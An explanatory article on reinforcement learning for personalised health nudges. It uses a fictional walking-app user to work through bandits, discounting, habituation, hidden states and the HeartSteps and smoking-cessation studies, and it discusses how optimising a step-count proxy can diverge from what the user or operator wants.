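# Reinforcement learning for personalised nudging, and what goes wrong when it optimises a proxy

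## Nudges, feedback and the terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program repeatedly chooses an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts how it chooses so that the scores rise. Engineers have used it for game-playing and robotics, and some health apps and online platforms now apply it to people. In these systems, the actions are messages and prompts, and the score comes from what the person does next. A fitness app may count steps after a reminder to walk, and a video platform may count minutes watched after a recommendation. Over time the program can learn which prompts raise the score for each person, and at what hour. Most of the difficulties with these systems arise because a rising score does not necessarily mean that the person is better off.

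The running example is a fictional walking app. It has one user, Ruth, who works at a desk and signed up because she wants to be more active. Each day at noon the app sends her an encouraging message that praises her recent walks, a planning message that prompts her to pick a time and a route, or nothing. It then counts her steps over the next 30 minutes. Real systems are similar. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) developed a learning algorithm that decides five times a day whether to send an activity suggestion to a user of HeartSteps, a physical activity app.

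### What counts as a nudge

The term "nudge" comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Nudge* (2008), they use "choice architecture" to mean the setting in which a person chooses, such as the order of dishes in a cafeteria or the default option on a form. A nudge is any feature of that setting that predictably alters behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not. In a footnote, they concede that some nudges demand mental effort, as when a cafeteria hides the sweets in a corner, and they require that this effort be small.

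Both messages pass the test, since Ruth can swipe either of them away and lose only a second or two. If her employer made a lunchtime walk compulsory, that would be an order, and if the app paid her a pound for each walk, that would be an incentive. *Misconceptions about nudges* (Sunstein, 2018) likewise counts reminders and warnings as nudges, but not subsidies, taxes or fines.

Plain information is harder to separate from a nudge. On Sunstein's broad definition, a satellite navigation device nudges, although it only recommends a route. *A review of nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) takes a narrower definition from Hansen's work, under which an intervention must work at least partly through people's biases, habits or limits of attention. Congiu and Moscati give the example of a message telling smokers that most of their peers have managed to quit. The message may correct a smoker's belief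 about how hard quitting is, but it may also appeal to the wish to fit in, and an observer cannot readily tell which of the two influenced the smoker. A message that most people in Ruth's office walk at lunch would have the same ambiguity.

The broad usage is more practical for a learning system, because the system favours a message if steps tended to rise after it, whether the rise came from information or from social pressure. A personalised nudge is therefore a prompt, default or framing that a system chooses for one person to influence a choice, without removing options or materially changing their cost.

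Mills (2020), in *Personalized nudging*, separates personalising the choice a nudge favours from personalising how the nudge reaches the person. The app could steer Ruth towards swimming because her knee hurts, or it could keep the goal of walking and change only how it prompts her. Health researchers divide the prompting further. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* lists the type, timing and amount of support. For Ruth, personalising the type means finding out whether praise or planning gets her out of the door, and personalising the timing means moving the noon message to 12:40 if that is when her meetings end. The amount is how often the app prompts her. Fewer prompts may work better, because people respond less as prompts repeat (habituation). Sometimes the best option is no nudge, as Behavioral Scientist's *The Future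 of Nudging Will Be Personal* points out, so "send nothing" belongs on the app's list of actions.

### State, action, reward, policy and discounting

The standard terms of reinforcement learning apply to the app fairly easily. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper for policymakers, defines them in plain language.

The state is the information about Ruth and her surroundings that the choice depends on. It includes the weather, the day of the week, her steps that morning and how many of last week's messages she opened. It also includes things the app cannot record, such as a bad night's sleep. In the textbook model, the Markov decision process, the state contains everything from the past that helps to predict what comes next, which is a strong assumption for a phone app.

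An action is one of the three things the app can do at noon. The reward is the number the app receives afterwards, here the step count for the next half hour. A policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. For example, on a dry weekday after an inactive morning, the policy might give the planning message a probability of 0.6, the encouraging message 0.1 and silence 0.3. The probabilities usually stay away from 0 and 1 while the app is learning, because it can find out what an action does only by sometimes taking it.

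Learning needs a single number by which to compare policies. The usual one is the expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $J(\pi)$ is its score. The app makes $T$ choices, numbered by $t$ starting from 0, so a 90-day programme with one choice a day has $T=90$. The reward after choice $t$ is $r_t$. The app multiplies each $r_t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less, and $\sum$ adds up the results. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything left to chance when $\pi$ selects the actions: the policy's own random draws, the weather, and Ruth's varying reactions.

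The choice of $\gamma$ alone can reverse a decision. Suppose a message brings 300 extra steps today but irritates Ruth, so that she takes 50 fewer steps after noon on each of the next ten days. With $\gamma=0$, only today counts and the message is worth 300 steps. With $\gamma=0.9$, the later losses come to about 293 discounted steps, so sending the message is still better by about 7 steps. With $\gamma=0.95$, the losses come to about 381, and it is better not to send it. Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie (2026), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes*, point out that developers of mobile health programmes have little evidence or practical guidance for setting $\gamma$.

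### What different methods learn from one response

Not every personalised system uses this objective, and many do not learn from their users at all. To see the differences, suppose that on a dry Tuesday the app sends the planning message and Ruth walks 900 steps in the next half hour.

Under a fixed rule, such as "send the planning message on dry weekdays", the 900 steps don't change how later messages are chosen. The rule adapts Ruth's messages to the weather, but a designer wrote it in advance and only a designer can revise it. *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (2023) notes that designers of adaptive health programmes often specify by hand which content goes with which context.

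One-off targeting replaces the designer's judgement with a predictive model. The operator trains the model on records of earlier users, and the model assigns newcomers with Ruth's age and habits to the planning message. Her 900 steps may enter the next round of training and benefit somebody else, but her own messages stay the same until the operator retrains the model and applies it to her again. A model that predicts who will walk after a message will also pick out people who would have walked anyway, so it is more useful to predict how much the message changes each person's walking compared with sending nothing.

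A contextual bandit learns from Ruth as it goes. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. The learner faces several machines with unknown payouts and must find the good ones by playing. After Tuesday the app raises its estimate of the planning message's reward on dry weekdays and becomes more likely to send it on the next one. It still tries the alternatives now and then, for example by Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best given the data so far. But a bandit treats each noon's decision separately and maximises the immediate reward. If the message irritates Ruth and she walks less on Wednesday, the app records a poor Wednesday but does not attribute it to Tuesday's message. This is the case $\gamma=0$ above, in which the irritating message always looks worth sending.

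With full reinforcement learning, the app uses Wednesday's state as well as Tuesday's steps, and estimates, directly or indirectly, how each action moves Ruth from one state to another. Albers (2025), in *Psychology-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situated Virtual Coaching in Smoking Cessation*, reserves the phrase "full RL" for methods that account for future as well as current states. Such methods need more data, because an effect spread over several weeks is harder to detect than a burst of steps after lunch. Karine and Marlin (2024), in *StepCountJITAI*, observe that data are scarce because real studies are expensive and slow. When Albers evaluated one of her models in simulation, the part that tracked movement to the next state contributed little, possibly because the activities meant to change smokers' beliefs had only small effects. A bandit is therefore a reasonable choice when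 prompts have little lasting effect, but it is risky when they wear people out.

### Just-in-time adaptive interventions

Health researchers call programmes like Ruth's just-in-time adaptive interventions, or JITAIs. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* defines a JITAI as a design that aims to give the right type and amount of support at the right time by adapting to a person's changing internal state and surroundings. The term covers both programmes with fixed rules and programmes that learn. A decision point is a moment at which the system chooses whether and how to intervene. Ruth's app has one a day. Wolf and colleagues describe Mobile Assistance for Regulating Smoking, a ten-day study of people trying to stop smoking, which had up to six a day. At each one, the researchers could randomise a participant to no prompt, a prompt suggesting a low-effort coping strategy,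 or a prompt suggesting a more demanding one.

*Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health* lists a distal outcome and a proximal outcome among the defining elements of a JITAI. The distal outcome is the programme's long-term goal, which for Ruth is better health and the fitness that comes with regular walking. The proximal outcome is a short-term result that designers expect to lead to the distal one, such as her steps in the next 30 minutes. The reward usually comes from the proximal outcome, because a learning algorithm needs frequent feedback and a wristband can supply a step count many times a day.

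That substitution assumes that the short-term result leads to the long-term one. Wolf and colleagues argue that proximal responses may not reflect long-term success when habits form slowly or treatments take time to work. Their example contrasts substance use the next day with substance use at six months. Their method instead estimates which policy gives the best result at the end of a study. Ruth, for example, might walk at noon instead of in the evening. The app would record 900 steps, but her total for the day would not change.

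### Two routes to the same method

Medical statisticians came to these methods through the problem of treating patients over time, when a doctor adjusts the treatment as the patient responds. Records of such care are hard to interpret because each treatment depends on how the earlier ones went. From the 1980s James Robins, and later Susan Murphy (a co-author of the HeartSteps paper) and others, worked out how to estimate what would have happened under a different sequence of treatments. Phones then increased the number of decisions per person from a handful to dozens or hundreds. *Microrandomized trials* sets out an experimental design for this setting, in which researchers randomise each participant's treatment again at every decision point so that they can measure how the effect of a prompt varies with time and circumstances. This produces a long sequence of states, actions and outcomes,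 the kind of data that reinforcement learning takes as input.

Gilbert and colleagues report that the large social media sites relied mostly on static models trained on viewing histories, while researchers at Google were already developing recommenders that used reinforcement learning. These appealed because they can respond to a sequence of interactions, whereas a static model works from a fixed picture of the user's interests. A commercial notification system can be described with the same mathematics as Ruth's app. It also has to choose whether to send something, what to send and when, and its engineers can use taps or return visits as the reward. But the two operate under different rules. Gilbert and colleagues note that optimising a policy on people is implicitly an experiment on them, and that nobody holds technology companies to the established ethical standards for such experiments.

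### The measure, the operator and the user

Three quantities are easy to confuse when an app appears to be working. The first is the number of steps Ruth's phone records after noon, which is what the app measures. This is the proxy reward, and it is the only one of the three that appears in the formula, where it is written $r_t$.

Operators can also use nudges for different ends. A public health service might want fewer heart attacks, and a company might want Ruth to renew her subscription. Thaler and Sunstein imagine a director of school cafeterias who could use the same technique, arranging the food, to make the pupils best off, to maximise profit, or to sell the goods of whichever supplier offers the largest bribe. Congiu and Moscati sort nudges by who benefits: some serve the person, some serve society, and commercial ones serve mainly the seller but must also benefit the customer.

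Ruth wants to climb the hill to her sister's house without stopping and, on bad days, to eat her lunch in peace. Thaler and Sunstein say that a nudge should leave people "better off, as judged by themselves". But Congiu and Moscati report that some critics doubt people have settled preferences to judge by, so Ruth's real interest is open to dispute.

The three can rise together for a long time. More noon steps may well mean that Ruth is fitter and the subscription is renewed. But they can also diverge, even if the app was designed well and in good faith. If Ruth leaves her phone on the desk and walks for half an hour, she gets the exercise that she and the health service wanted, but the app records no steps. If walking becomes a habit and she deletes the app, the programme has succeeded for her, but the company, which depends on subscriptions, has lost a customer.

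## Modelling a person whose state changes

Ruth may be tired, busy or bored with the app on Monday, and the message that worked on Friday may have no effect. A learning system can respond to such changes only if its record of her state reflects them; otherwise it cannot distinguish them from random variation.

### Sensed, asked and inferred

The part of the state that is easiest to measure comes from sensors and logs. Ruth's phone supplies the time, her location and her recent steps, and the app's records show how many prompts it sent this week and how many she opened. Sensors and logs don't record motivation or energy, so some programmes ask about them. In *Addressing people’s current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2022) studied a virtual coach that prepared people to quit smoking. Participants answered ten questions in every session,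 including whether they felt able to do an activity, knew why it mattered and wanted to do it.

Engagement (how much Ruth still takes part in the programme) and receptivity (whether she can take in a prompt at a given moment) are harder to measure. Unless Ruth reports them, the app has to infer them from signs such as a full calendar or several unopened messages in a row.

Questions take effort to answer. A personality questionnaire would take less effort over time, because a person has to answer it only once. Using 2,366 records from the smoking experiment, Albers found that momentary states predicted people's effort better than characteristics measurable before the programme began. She attributes this to a state such as motivation being closer to the behaviour than a trait such as personality.

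### Beliefs about a hidden state

When part of the state is hidden, the Markov decision process becomes a partially observable one. Ruth still moves from state to state, but the app receives only evidence about which state she is in. It therefore stores a probability for each hidden state, together called a belief, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives.

Suppose that Ruth is either receptive or tired, and that the app starts with a probability of 0.6 for receptive. From past data it estimates that she ignores 30% of prompts when receptive and 80% when tired. At noon it sends the planning message and she ignores it. The probability that she was receptive is now

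$$P(\text{receptive}\mid\text{ignored})=\frac{0.3\times 0.6}{0.3\times 0.6+0.8\times 0.4}=\frac{0.18}{0.50}=0.36$$

Before the next decision, the app also has to account for how Ruth's state may have changed overnight. If a receptive Ruth stays receptive with probability 0.8, and a tired Ruth recovers with probability 0.4, the app's belief that she is receptive on the second day is 0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.4, or about 0.54. A second ignored prompt would lower it to about 0.31. If the app stays silent instead and learns nothing new about her, the belief rises to about 0.62 by the third day. A prompt is therefore useful beyond the steps it adds, because Ruth's reaction is evidence about her state.

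A designer could round the belief, so that anything above 0.5 counts as "receptive", but the app would then act the same at 0.54 as at 0.95. *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* reports that carrying the uncertainty into the decision becomes critical as inferences about the context become less certain. It also reports that policy gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy's probabilities to raise the reward, can be remarkably robust when part of a person's behavioural state is hidden.

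### Habituation over twenty days

Ruth's tiredness may come from her job, but the app can also cause it. In a simple model of habituation, a prompt adds 400 × *h* steps, where *h* is Ruth's responsiveness and starts at 1. Each prompt multiplies *h* by 0.8, and each day without a prompt closes half the gap between *h* and 1.

If the app prompts her daily, the first prompt adds 400 steps, the second 320 and the third 256. By day 20 a prompt adds about 6. The total is

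$$400\times\frac{1-0.8^{20}}{1-0.8}\approx 1{,}977$$

If the app prompts her every other day, *h* falls to 0.8 after the first prompt and recovers to 0.9 before the second. It then settles near 0.83 at each prompt, so the later prompts add about 333 steps each. Ten prompts add about 3,444 steps, far more than twenty prompts did. A prompt every third day adds only about 2,656. Prompting her two days in a row and then skipping a day adds about 3,986, more than any of these schedules.

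A learner that maximises only today's steps will not find these schedules. Even if it knows *h* exactly, it will prompt every day, because 400 × *h* is always above zero. On day four of daily prompting, *h* is 0.512. Prompting on days four, five and six adds about 500 steps, whereas skipping day four and prompting on days five and six adds about 544.

*Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) reports this over-prompting in a simulated walking programme. Each message raises habituation by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1, and each day without one reduces it by a tenth. A learner that maximised immediate reward tended to send more messages than was best in the long run. Karine and Marlin chose these rates, so the simulation shows how over-prompting can arise but not how common it is among real users.

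### Giving the learner a memory

Designers can give a bandit some memory, commonly by adding a hand-made feature. HeartSteps used recent dose, which counts the prompts sent over the past few days. The bandit can then learn that a prompt has less effect after a week with many prompts. But as the day-four comparison shows, it still has no incentive in its reward to withhold prompts unless the designer subtracts a penalty for burden. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* that such methods treat the context as exogenous, meaning that it changes for reasons unrelated to the system's own choices.

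In a restless bandit, the payoff of each action can change over time whether or not the learner picks it. The version closest to Ruth's case is a recovering bandit, in which an action loses effect when the learner uses it and regains it during a rest, as *h* does. If each action has its own *h*, the app can switch to praise while the planning message recovers. This works well if Ruth is tired of a particular wording, but badly if she is tired of being interrupted at lunch, because the praise will tire her too.

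### A model in which adherence feeds back

Pulick and colleagues instead use a single engagement state for all prompts and write down how it moves. The number $x_t$ stands for the person's capacity to act on a recommendation on day $t$. The system has $M$ possible recommendations and makes at most one a day. The model is

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b^{\top}u_t+c^{\top}d_t+w_t$$

$$P(d_t^i=1\mid x_t,u_t)=u_t^i\,\sigma(x_t+\mu_i),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

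The list $u_t$ has a 1 for the recommendation the system makes and 0 everywhere else, or all zeros if it makes none. The list $d_t$ likewise records whether the person followed it. The number $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of today's engagement carries over to tomorrow. The effects of being asked are in $b$, the effects of complying are in $c$, and $w_t$ is random noise. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\mu_i$ is higher for recommendations the person follows more readily. Adherence is endogenous because it depends on engagement, which depends on earlier requests and whether the person followed them.

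For Ruth's planning message, let $a=0.5$, $b=-0.4$, $c=0.6$ and $\mu=-0.5$, and start from $x=0$. She goes for a walk with probability 0.38. If she goes, leaving noise aside, $x$ rises to 0.2 and she would follow tomorrow's message with probability 0.43. If she does not go, $x$ falls to −0.4 and that probability falls to 0.29. On average the request lowers her engagement, because −0.4 + 0.6 × 0.38 is about −0.17. The average effect is positive only if she is more than two-thirds likely to comply, so the same message can raise an engaged person's engagement and lower a tired person's.

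The reward in the model is

$$r_t=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\rho_i d_t^i-\beta\,\sigma(\beta_0-x_t)$$

Each recommendation the person follows earns a fixed value $\rho_i$, which clinicians would set. The second term penalises low engagement to account for the risk that the person drops out. The size of the penalty depends on $\beta$, and $\beta_0$ sets the level of engagement at which it starts to apply. The system maximises the discounted sum of these rewards.

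Their algorithm, UCB-BOLD, estimates $a$, $b$, $c$ and $\mu$ for a new person from that person's responses. It plans ahead, with a bonus for actions whose effects are still uncertain. Pulick and colleagues prove that its regret, the accumulated shortfall against the best policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of days, so the average shortfall per day shrinks.

To test the algorithm, they first ran a trial with 16 people at work. Every hour, for up to four working weeks, each participant was randomly assigned a prompt to stand up, a prompt to take a short walk, or no prompt. The fitted model suggested that prompts lowered engagement, especially prompts to walk, and that complying raised it. They then drew 100 synthetic patients from the fitted model and simulated two years of daily recommendations. On a scale where 0 is the best policy and 1 is roughly random choice, UCB-BOLD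 typically scored 0.30 among the worst-served 5% of patients, compared with 0.66 for the next-best algorithm and 0.87 for a bandit that ignored the future. In some settings, though, a short-sighted or fixed rule was good enough for up to about half of the patients, because one action was best for them almost regardless of their engagement.

This comparison favours UCB-BOLD, since the synthetic patients follow the equations the algorithm assumes. Pulick and colleagues state that they did not use the trial to test those equations against alternatives. They also carried hourly responses over to a daily timescale, and they added a motivating action that was not in the trial and places no burden on the patient. The largest gap between the simulation and practice is that the simulated algorithm was given the exact value of engagement, $x$, whereas the 16 workers never reported theirs, so the fitting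 procedure had to infer it. To use the algorithm, Ruth would have to report her engagement every day without fail.

### Experiments with people who smoke

Albers and colleagues tested with real people whether modelling current and future states helps. In the 2022 experiment, 671 daily smokers talked with a text-based coach in up to five sessions. In each session, the coach suggested a preparatory activity, such as ranking one's reasons for quitting. It accompanied the suggestion with an appeal to experts, to what similar people do or to the smoker's own commitment, with a request for an if-then plan, or with nothing. At the next session, people rated their effort on the activity from 0 to 10.

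The coach chose among these five options at random for two sessions and then followed one of four policies. The first and simplest used the option with the best average result overall, and the second used the one with the best average result for people in the same state. The third also counted the discounted results expected in later states. The fourth also gave more weight to data from people with a similar personality and readiness to exercise. Because they had only 516 records for training, Albers and colleagues reduced the ten answers to three yes-or-no features, which gives eight states.

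At the last measurement, mean effort was 5.88 under the policy with lookahead, 5.59 under the simplest one and 5.11 under the one that weighted people by similarity. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of about 3. The analysis gave a probability of only 39% that more elaborate policies raised effort more overall, and 70% that they produced larger gains between the last two sessions. Among people who felt involved in their activities, the latter probability was 96%. But the researchers measured involvement at the end of the study, when the coach's messages could already have affected it. They also suspect that novelty distorted the training data, which came from the first two sessions, when people still expected a lot from the coach.

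Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies*, shifted the focus from how the coach persuades people to which activities it proposes. They collected 1,710 records from 542 smokers who received randomly chosen activities. For part of the state, the coach asked people about their energy and which skills they thought would help them quit. For the rest, it used reported effort to keep a running estimate of how far each person had built six competencies that experts consider important, such as practical skills. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people doing five activities each and removed parts of the model step by step.

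| What the policy took into account | Share of competencies built |
|---|---|
| Current state and all modelled changes | 91% |
| The same, without learned changes in beliefs and energy | 90% |
| Current state only | 89% |
| Current competencies only | 76% |
| Current beliefs and energy only | 56% |
| Nothing (random activity) | 54% |

Nearly all of the improvement over random choice came from information about the present, and none of the learned policies used the activities designed to change people's beliefs. The simulation assumes that a competency never declines, which removes one reason to plan ahead.

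Lookahead matters more when an action works with a delay. In *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback*, Albers, Melo and colleagues (2025) gave 679 smokers and vapers a 20% chance of receiving a message from a human coach between sessions. The immediate effect on effort was only 0.05 standard deviations, and uncertain. The effect of having received a message earlier, for instance two sessions before, was 0.25. A bandit would miss most of this benefit because it optimises only the immediate effect.

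The researchers sorted people into 12 states by how important they found preparing to quit, how confident they felt about it and how much they valued human feedback. In simulations of 100 steps, mean effort reached 6.32 without feedback and 6.97 with constant feedback. The best policy reached 7.08 by withholding feedback in two states where people found preparation important but either lacked confidence or did not much value human feedback. These simulations extend far beyond the data, since each person had at most five sessions.

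*Targeting Key Risk Factors for Cardiovascular Disease in At-Risk Individuals* describes an application closer to Ruth's app. Its algorithm starts from a daily step goal based on the user's recent activity and adjusts it for current and future states such as mood and motivation. In simulations based on human data, a well-chosen goal could make users more likely to enter a state in which they would reach their recommended goal.

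### Reading the state from what people write

Eight or twelve states leave out most of what can happen to a person. Karine and Marlin point out that a system that uses only location, weather, temperature and recent activity cannot account for flu or a sprained ankle. Adding a feature for every obstacle would require far more data, so they let participants describe their condition in their own words. A Thompson sampler with a small state proposes a message. A language model then reads the description and a short account of the programme, and either lets the message through or withholds it. It cannot write messages, so the designers control the content.

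The test was entirely simulated. ChatGPT wrote 500 descriptions of people who could walk and 500 of people who could not, and the simulated participants used these as their replies. Llama 3 70B, the largest of three open models, made the right decision 99.9% of the time. Gemma 2 9B was right 91.8% of the time and Llama 3 8B 88.1%, and both erred mostly by blocking messages they should have allowed. The filter clearly helped when participants often became unable to walk, but made little difference when this was rare. In one setting where badly timed messages sharply raised the risk of dropout, no participant without the filter stayed for the full 50 days.

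Part of this gain came from sending fewer messages and had nothing to do with injuries. With the filter, total steps were higher in the settings where participants were more often unable to walk, even though they took no steps on those days. Blocking messages reduced their habituation, which offset the sampler's tendency to over-prompt. Karine and Marlin suggest that this may also explain why the most accurate language model did not produce the most steps. A sampler that scheduled its own days without messages might therefore gain less from the filter.

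Real descriptions would be harder to interpret than ChatGPT's. The reasons ChatGPT gave for not walking also mix inability ("I twisted my ankle") with reluctance ("I do not want to walk"), and a walking programme may need to treat the two differently. The simulated sampler also received the exact levels of habituation and dropout risk, which no phone could supply.

### Thin data and silent users

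According to Karine and Marlin, such studies are usually limited to fewer than ten decision points a day, tens to low hundreds of participants, and several weeks to a year per person. Ruth's 90-day programme gives the app 90 noons to learn from. Three yes-or-no features and three actions make 24 combinations, so the app has on average fewer than four noons for each. Ten such features would make 3,072 combinations. Designers can drop features, pool data across people or impose equations like those of Pulick and colleagues, but they must then assume, respectively, that the dropped features matter little, that other people respond as Ruth does, or that her engagement follows the equations.

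Data also go missing for reasons connected with the person's state, which is called informative missingness. In the study of smoking activities, Albers and colleagues paid participants, but only 349 of the 682 who began completed the fifth session, so the later records describe only the people who stayed.

The same bias can arise within one person. Suppose Ruth's energy is 7 out of 10 on good days, which make up 60% of the total, and 3 on bad days. An app asks about her energy each morning, and she answers on 90% of good days but only 30% of bad ones. Her true average is 5.4, but the average of her answers is about 6.3. An app that ignores missing answers will overestimate her energy and may prompt her when she is worn out. It would do better to treat a missing answer as evidence of a bad day. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a bad day rises from 40% to about 82% when she does not answer.

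Ruth may still leave a blank because she is ill, on holiday or tired of the questions. Her step counts are just as ambiguous. If they drop during two weeks of daily prompts, the cause could be habituation or rain. To distinguish the two, the app has to skip the noon prompt on randomly chosen days and compare her steps on those days with her steps on prompted days. Rain lowers her steps on both kinds of day, whereas habituation narrows the difference between them.

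## Choosing a nudge and learning from the response

The app's random choices separate the effects of habituation from those of rain. They also let the app find out which message suits Ruth, in a cycle it repeats every noon.

On a dry Wednesday, the app assembles the state: the weather, Ruth's 1,100 steps so far that day and the two prompts she received earlier in the week. It then checks whether she is available for a prompt. HeartSteps, for example, sends nothing if the phone's sensors suggest that the user is driving or, as *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reports, already walking. If Ruth is available, the app computes a probability for each action, perhaps 0.6 for the planning message and 0.2 each for the encouraging message and silence. It picks one action at random according to these probabilities and carries it out. Half an hour later, it reads her step count,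 which is the proximal outcome, and updates its estimates. HeartSteps updates its estimates once a night. The app uses the new estimates to compute Thursday's probabilities.

At noon each day, the app stores the state, the action and the probability with which it chose that action. Most later analysis depends on that probability.

### Thompson sampling with two messages

Leaving silence aside for now, we can say a message "works" if Ruth takes at least 500 steps in the next half hour. The encouraging message, A, has worked 12 of the 40 times it was sent, and the planning message, B, 6 of 15. Before it had data, the app treated every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, this prior becomes the posterior distribution Beta($s+1$, $n-s+1$), with mean $(s+1)/(n+2)$. The posterior for A is Beta(13, 29), with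 a mean of about 0.31, and for B it is Beta(7, 10), with a mean of about 0.41.

Thompson sampling draws one success rate at random from each posterior and sends the message with the higher draw. B has the higher mean, but its posterior is also wider, because B has been tried only 15 times and A 40 times. B's draw is higher about 77% of the time, so the app sends B that often. Sending B tomorrow would raise that share to 84% if B works and lower it to 72% if B fails.

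An app could instead try each message a few times and then settle on the one with the better record. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, list this rule, known as explore-then-commit, among the simplest ways to balance exploration (trying uncertain actions to learn about them) against exploitation (using the action that looks best so far). Early bad luck can make the app settle on the worse message. Suppose that message A works 30% of the time and message B 40%, and that the app tries each three times. There is about a 14% chance that B fails all three times while A works at least once. The app would then send A for the rest of the programme and never collect the data that could correct the mistake. Thompson sampling would send B less often after three failures but would still try it occasionally.

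On nearly a quarter of noons, the app explores by sending Ruth the message it currently rates lower. This is easier to justify early in a 90-day programme, when what the app learns can improve later messages, than in the last week.

### Adding the context

Separate counts for every combination of weather, weekday and recent prompts would soon run out of data. The usual remedy is a linear model, which shares information between similar situations. With $A_t=1$ if the app sends a prompt and $A_t=0$ if it stays silent, the reward is

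$$R_t=g(S_t)^{\top}\alpha+A_t\,f(S_t)^{\top}\beta+\varepsilon_t$$

The first term predicts Ruth's steps if she gets no prompt, from a list of features $g(S_t)$ with weights $\alpha$. The second is the number of steps a prompt adds, which depends on a shorter list of features $f(S_t)$ with weights $\beta$. The last term, $\varepsilon_t$, is noise. The app starts with a normal prior for $\beta$ and updates it to a normal posterior with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It sends a prompt with probability equal to the posterior probability that the prompt would add steps.

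Suppose the posterior mean effect of a prompt is 60 steps on dry days and −20 on wet ones, each with a standard deviation of 60. On a dry day the estimate is one standard deviation above zero, which gives a sending probability of 0.84. On a wet day it is a third of a standard deviation below zero, which gives 0.37. If more data left both estimates unchanged and halved the standard deviations, the probabilities would move further apart, to about 0.98 and 0.25.

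### How HeartSteps decides

Liao and colleagues adapted this method for the second version of HeartSteps, a 90-day trial for people with stage 1 hypertension. They could build on the first version, a 42-day trial in which 37 sedentary adults received suggestions at random, with a probability of 0.3 at each of five daily decision points.

The reward is the logarithm of the user's step count in the 30 minutes after the decision point. On a log scale, going from 100 steps to 200 counts for as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one long run does not outweigh a week of short walks. The team chose most of the features using data from the first version. Steps in the previous half hour predicted steps in the next one well, but they did not predict how much a suggestion would add, so the team included them in $g$ but not $f$. The features in $f$ are the recent dose of suggestions, the user's location,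 how much their steps at that time of day had varied over the past week, and how much they used the app. The first version had not recorded app use, but the team expected it to matter.

The full reward model contains one more device:

$$R_t=m_t+(A_t-\pi_t)\,f(S_t)^{\top}\beta+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the algorithm's probability of sending a nudge. The baseline $m_t$ is the model's prediction of the reward before the algorithm draws an action, and it depends on both lists of features and on $\pi_t$. Because the algorithm drew $A_t$ with exactly that probability, $A_t-\pi_t$ averages zero in every state. If the baseline misses that a user always walks more on Saturdays, the mistake therefore adds noise but does not bias $\beta$. This protection does not extend to the model of the effect itself, $f(S_t)^{\top}\beta$, which gives at best an approximation if it is wrong.

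The dose variable $X_t$ measures how many suggestions the user has recently received:

$$X_{t+1}=0.95\,X_t+\mathbb{1}\{\text{any suggestion since the last decision point}\}$$

The last term is 1 if the user received a suggestion and 0 if not. It also counts the separate messages that HeartSteps sends to people who have been sitting for a long time, because they also add to the burden. Starting from zero, a day with a suggestion at every decision point raises $X$ to about 4.5, and a day without messages then lowers it to about 3.5.

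Dose enters the decision twice. It is one of the features in $f$, and the algorithm also uses it to estimate what a suggestion now will cost later. For this purpose Liao and colleagues assume a deliberately crude world in which the weather, the location and the user's availability vary independently of anything the app does, and a suggestion affects the future only by raising the dose. In that world the algorithm can compute $H(x,a)$, the discounted reward it expects from the next decision point onwards if the dose is now $x$ and it takes action $a$. The delayed cost of a suggestion is

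$$\eta(x)=\gamma\,[H(x,0)-H(x,1)]$$

and the algorithm sends with the probability that the immediate effect exceeds this cost:

$$P(\text{send})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(s)^{\top}\mu-\eta(x)}{\sqrt{f(s)^{\top}\Sigma f(s)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Take Ruth's dry day again, with an estimated effect of 60 steps and a standard deviation of 60. If her recent dose puts the delayed cost at 30 steps, the probability of sending falls from 0.84 to 0.69. At a cost of 90 steps it falls to 0.31.

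The proxy reward in HeartSteps is the step count. Liao and colleagues use "proxy" in a different sense when they call $\eta$ a proxy for the delayed effect, since $\eta$ is an estimate of future steps. A better $\eta$ would help the algorithm raise step counts over several days, but would leave open whether step counts are the right thing to raise.

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far ahead $\eta$ accounts for effects. In simulations built from the first version's data, Liao and colleagues tried six values, and 0.9 performed best in all three rounds of testing. Gazi and colleagues interpret a discount factor as an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ decisions, which here is ten decision points, or two days. An effect one week (35 decision points) later is weighted at less than 3% of its size. The adjustment therefore handles fatigue from today's messages better than a gradual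 loss of interest in the app.

Finally, the algorithm keeps the probability of sending a suggestion within a fixed range, which was 0.1 to 0.8 in the published design. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, give the range as 0.2 to 0.8 for the trial itself. The limits keep the algorithm exploring in case the user changes, and they keep the data usable for questions that researchers think of after the trial. They also set a minimum burden on the user. With five decision points a day and a minimum probability of 0.2, a user who is always available receives one suggestion a day on average, even if the algorithm estimates that suggestions have no effect on them.

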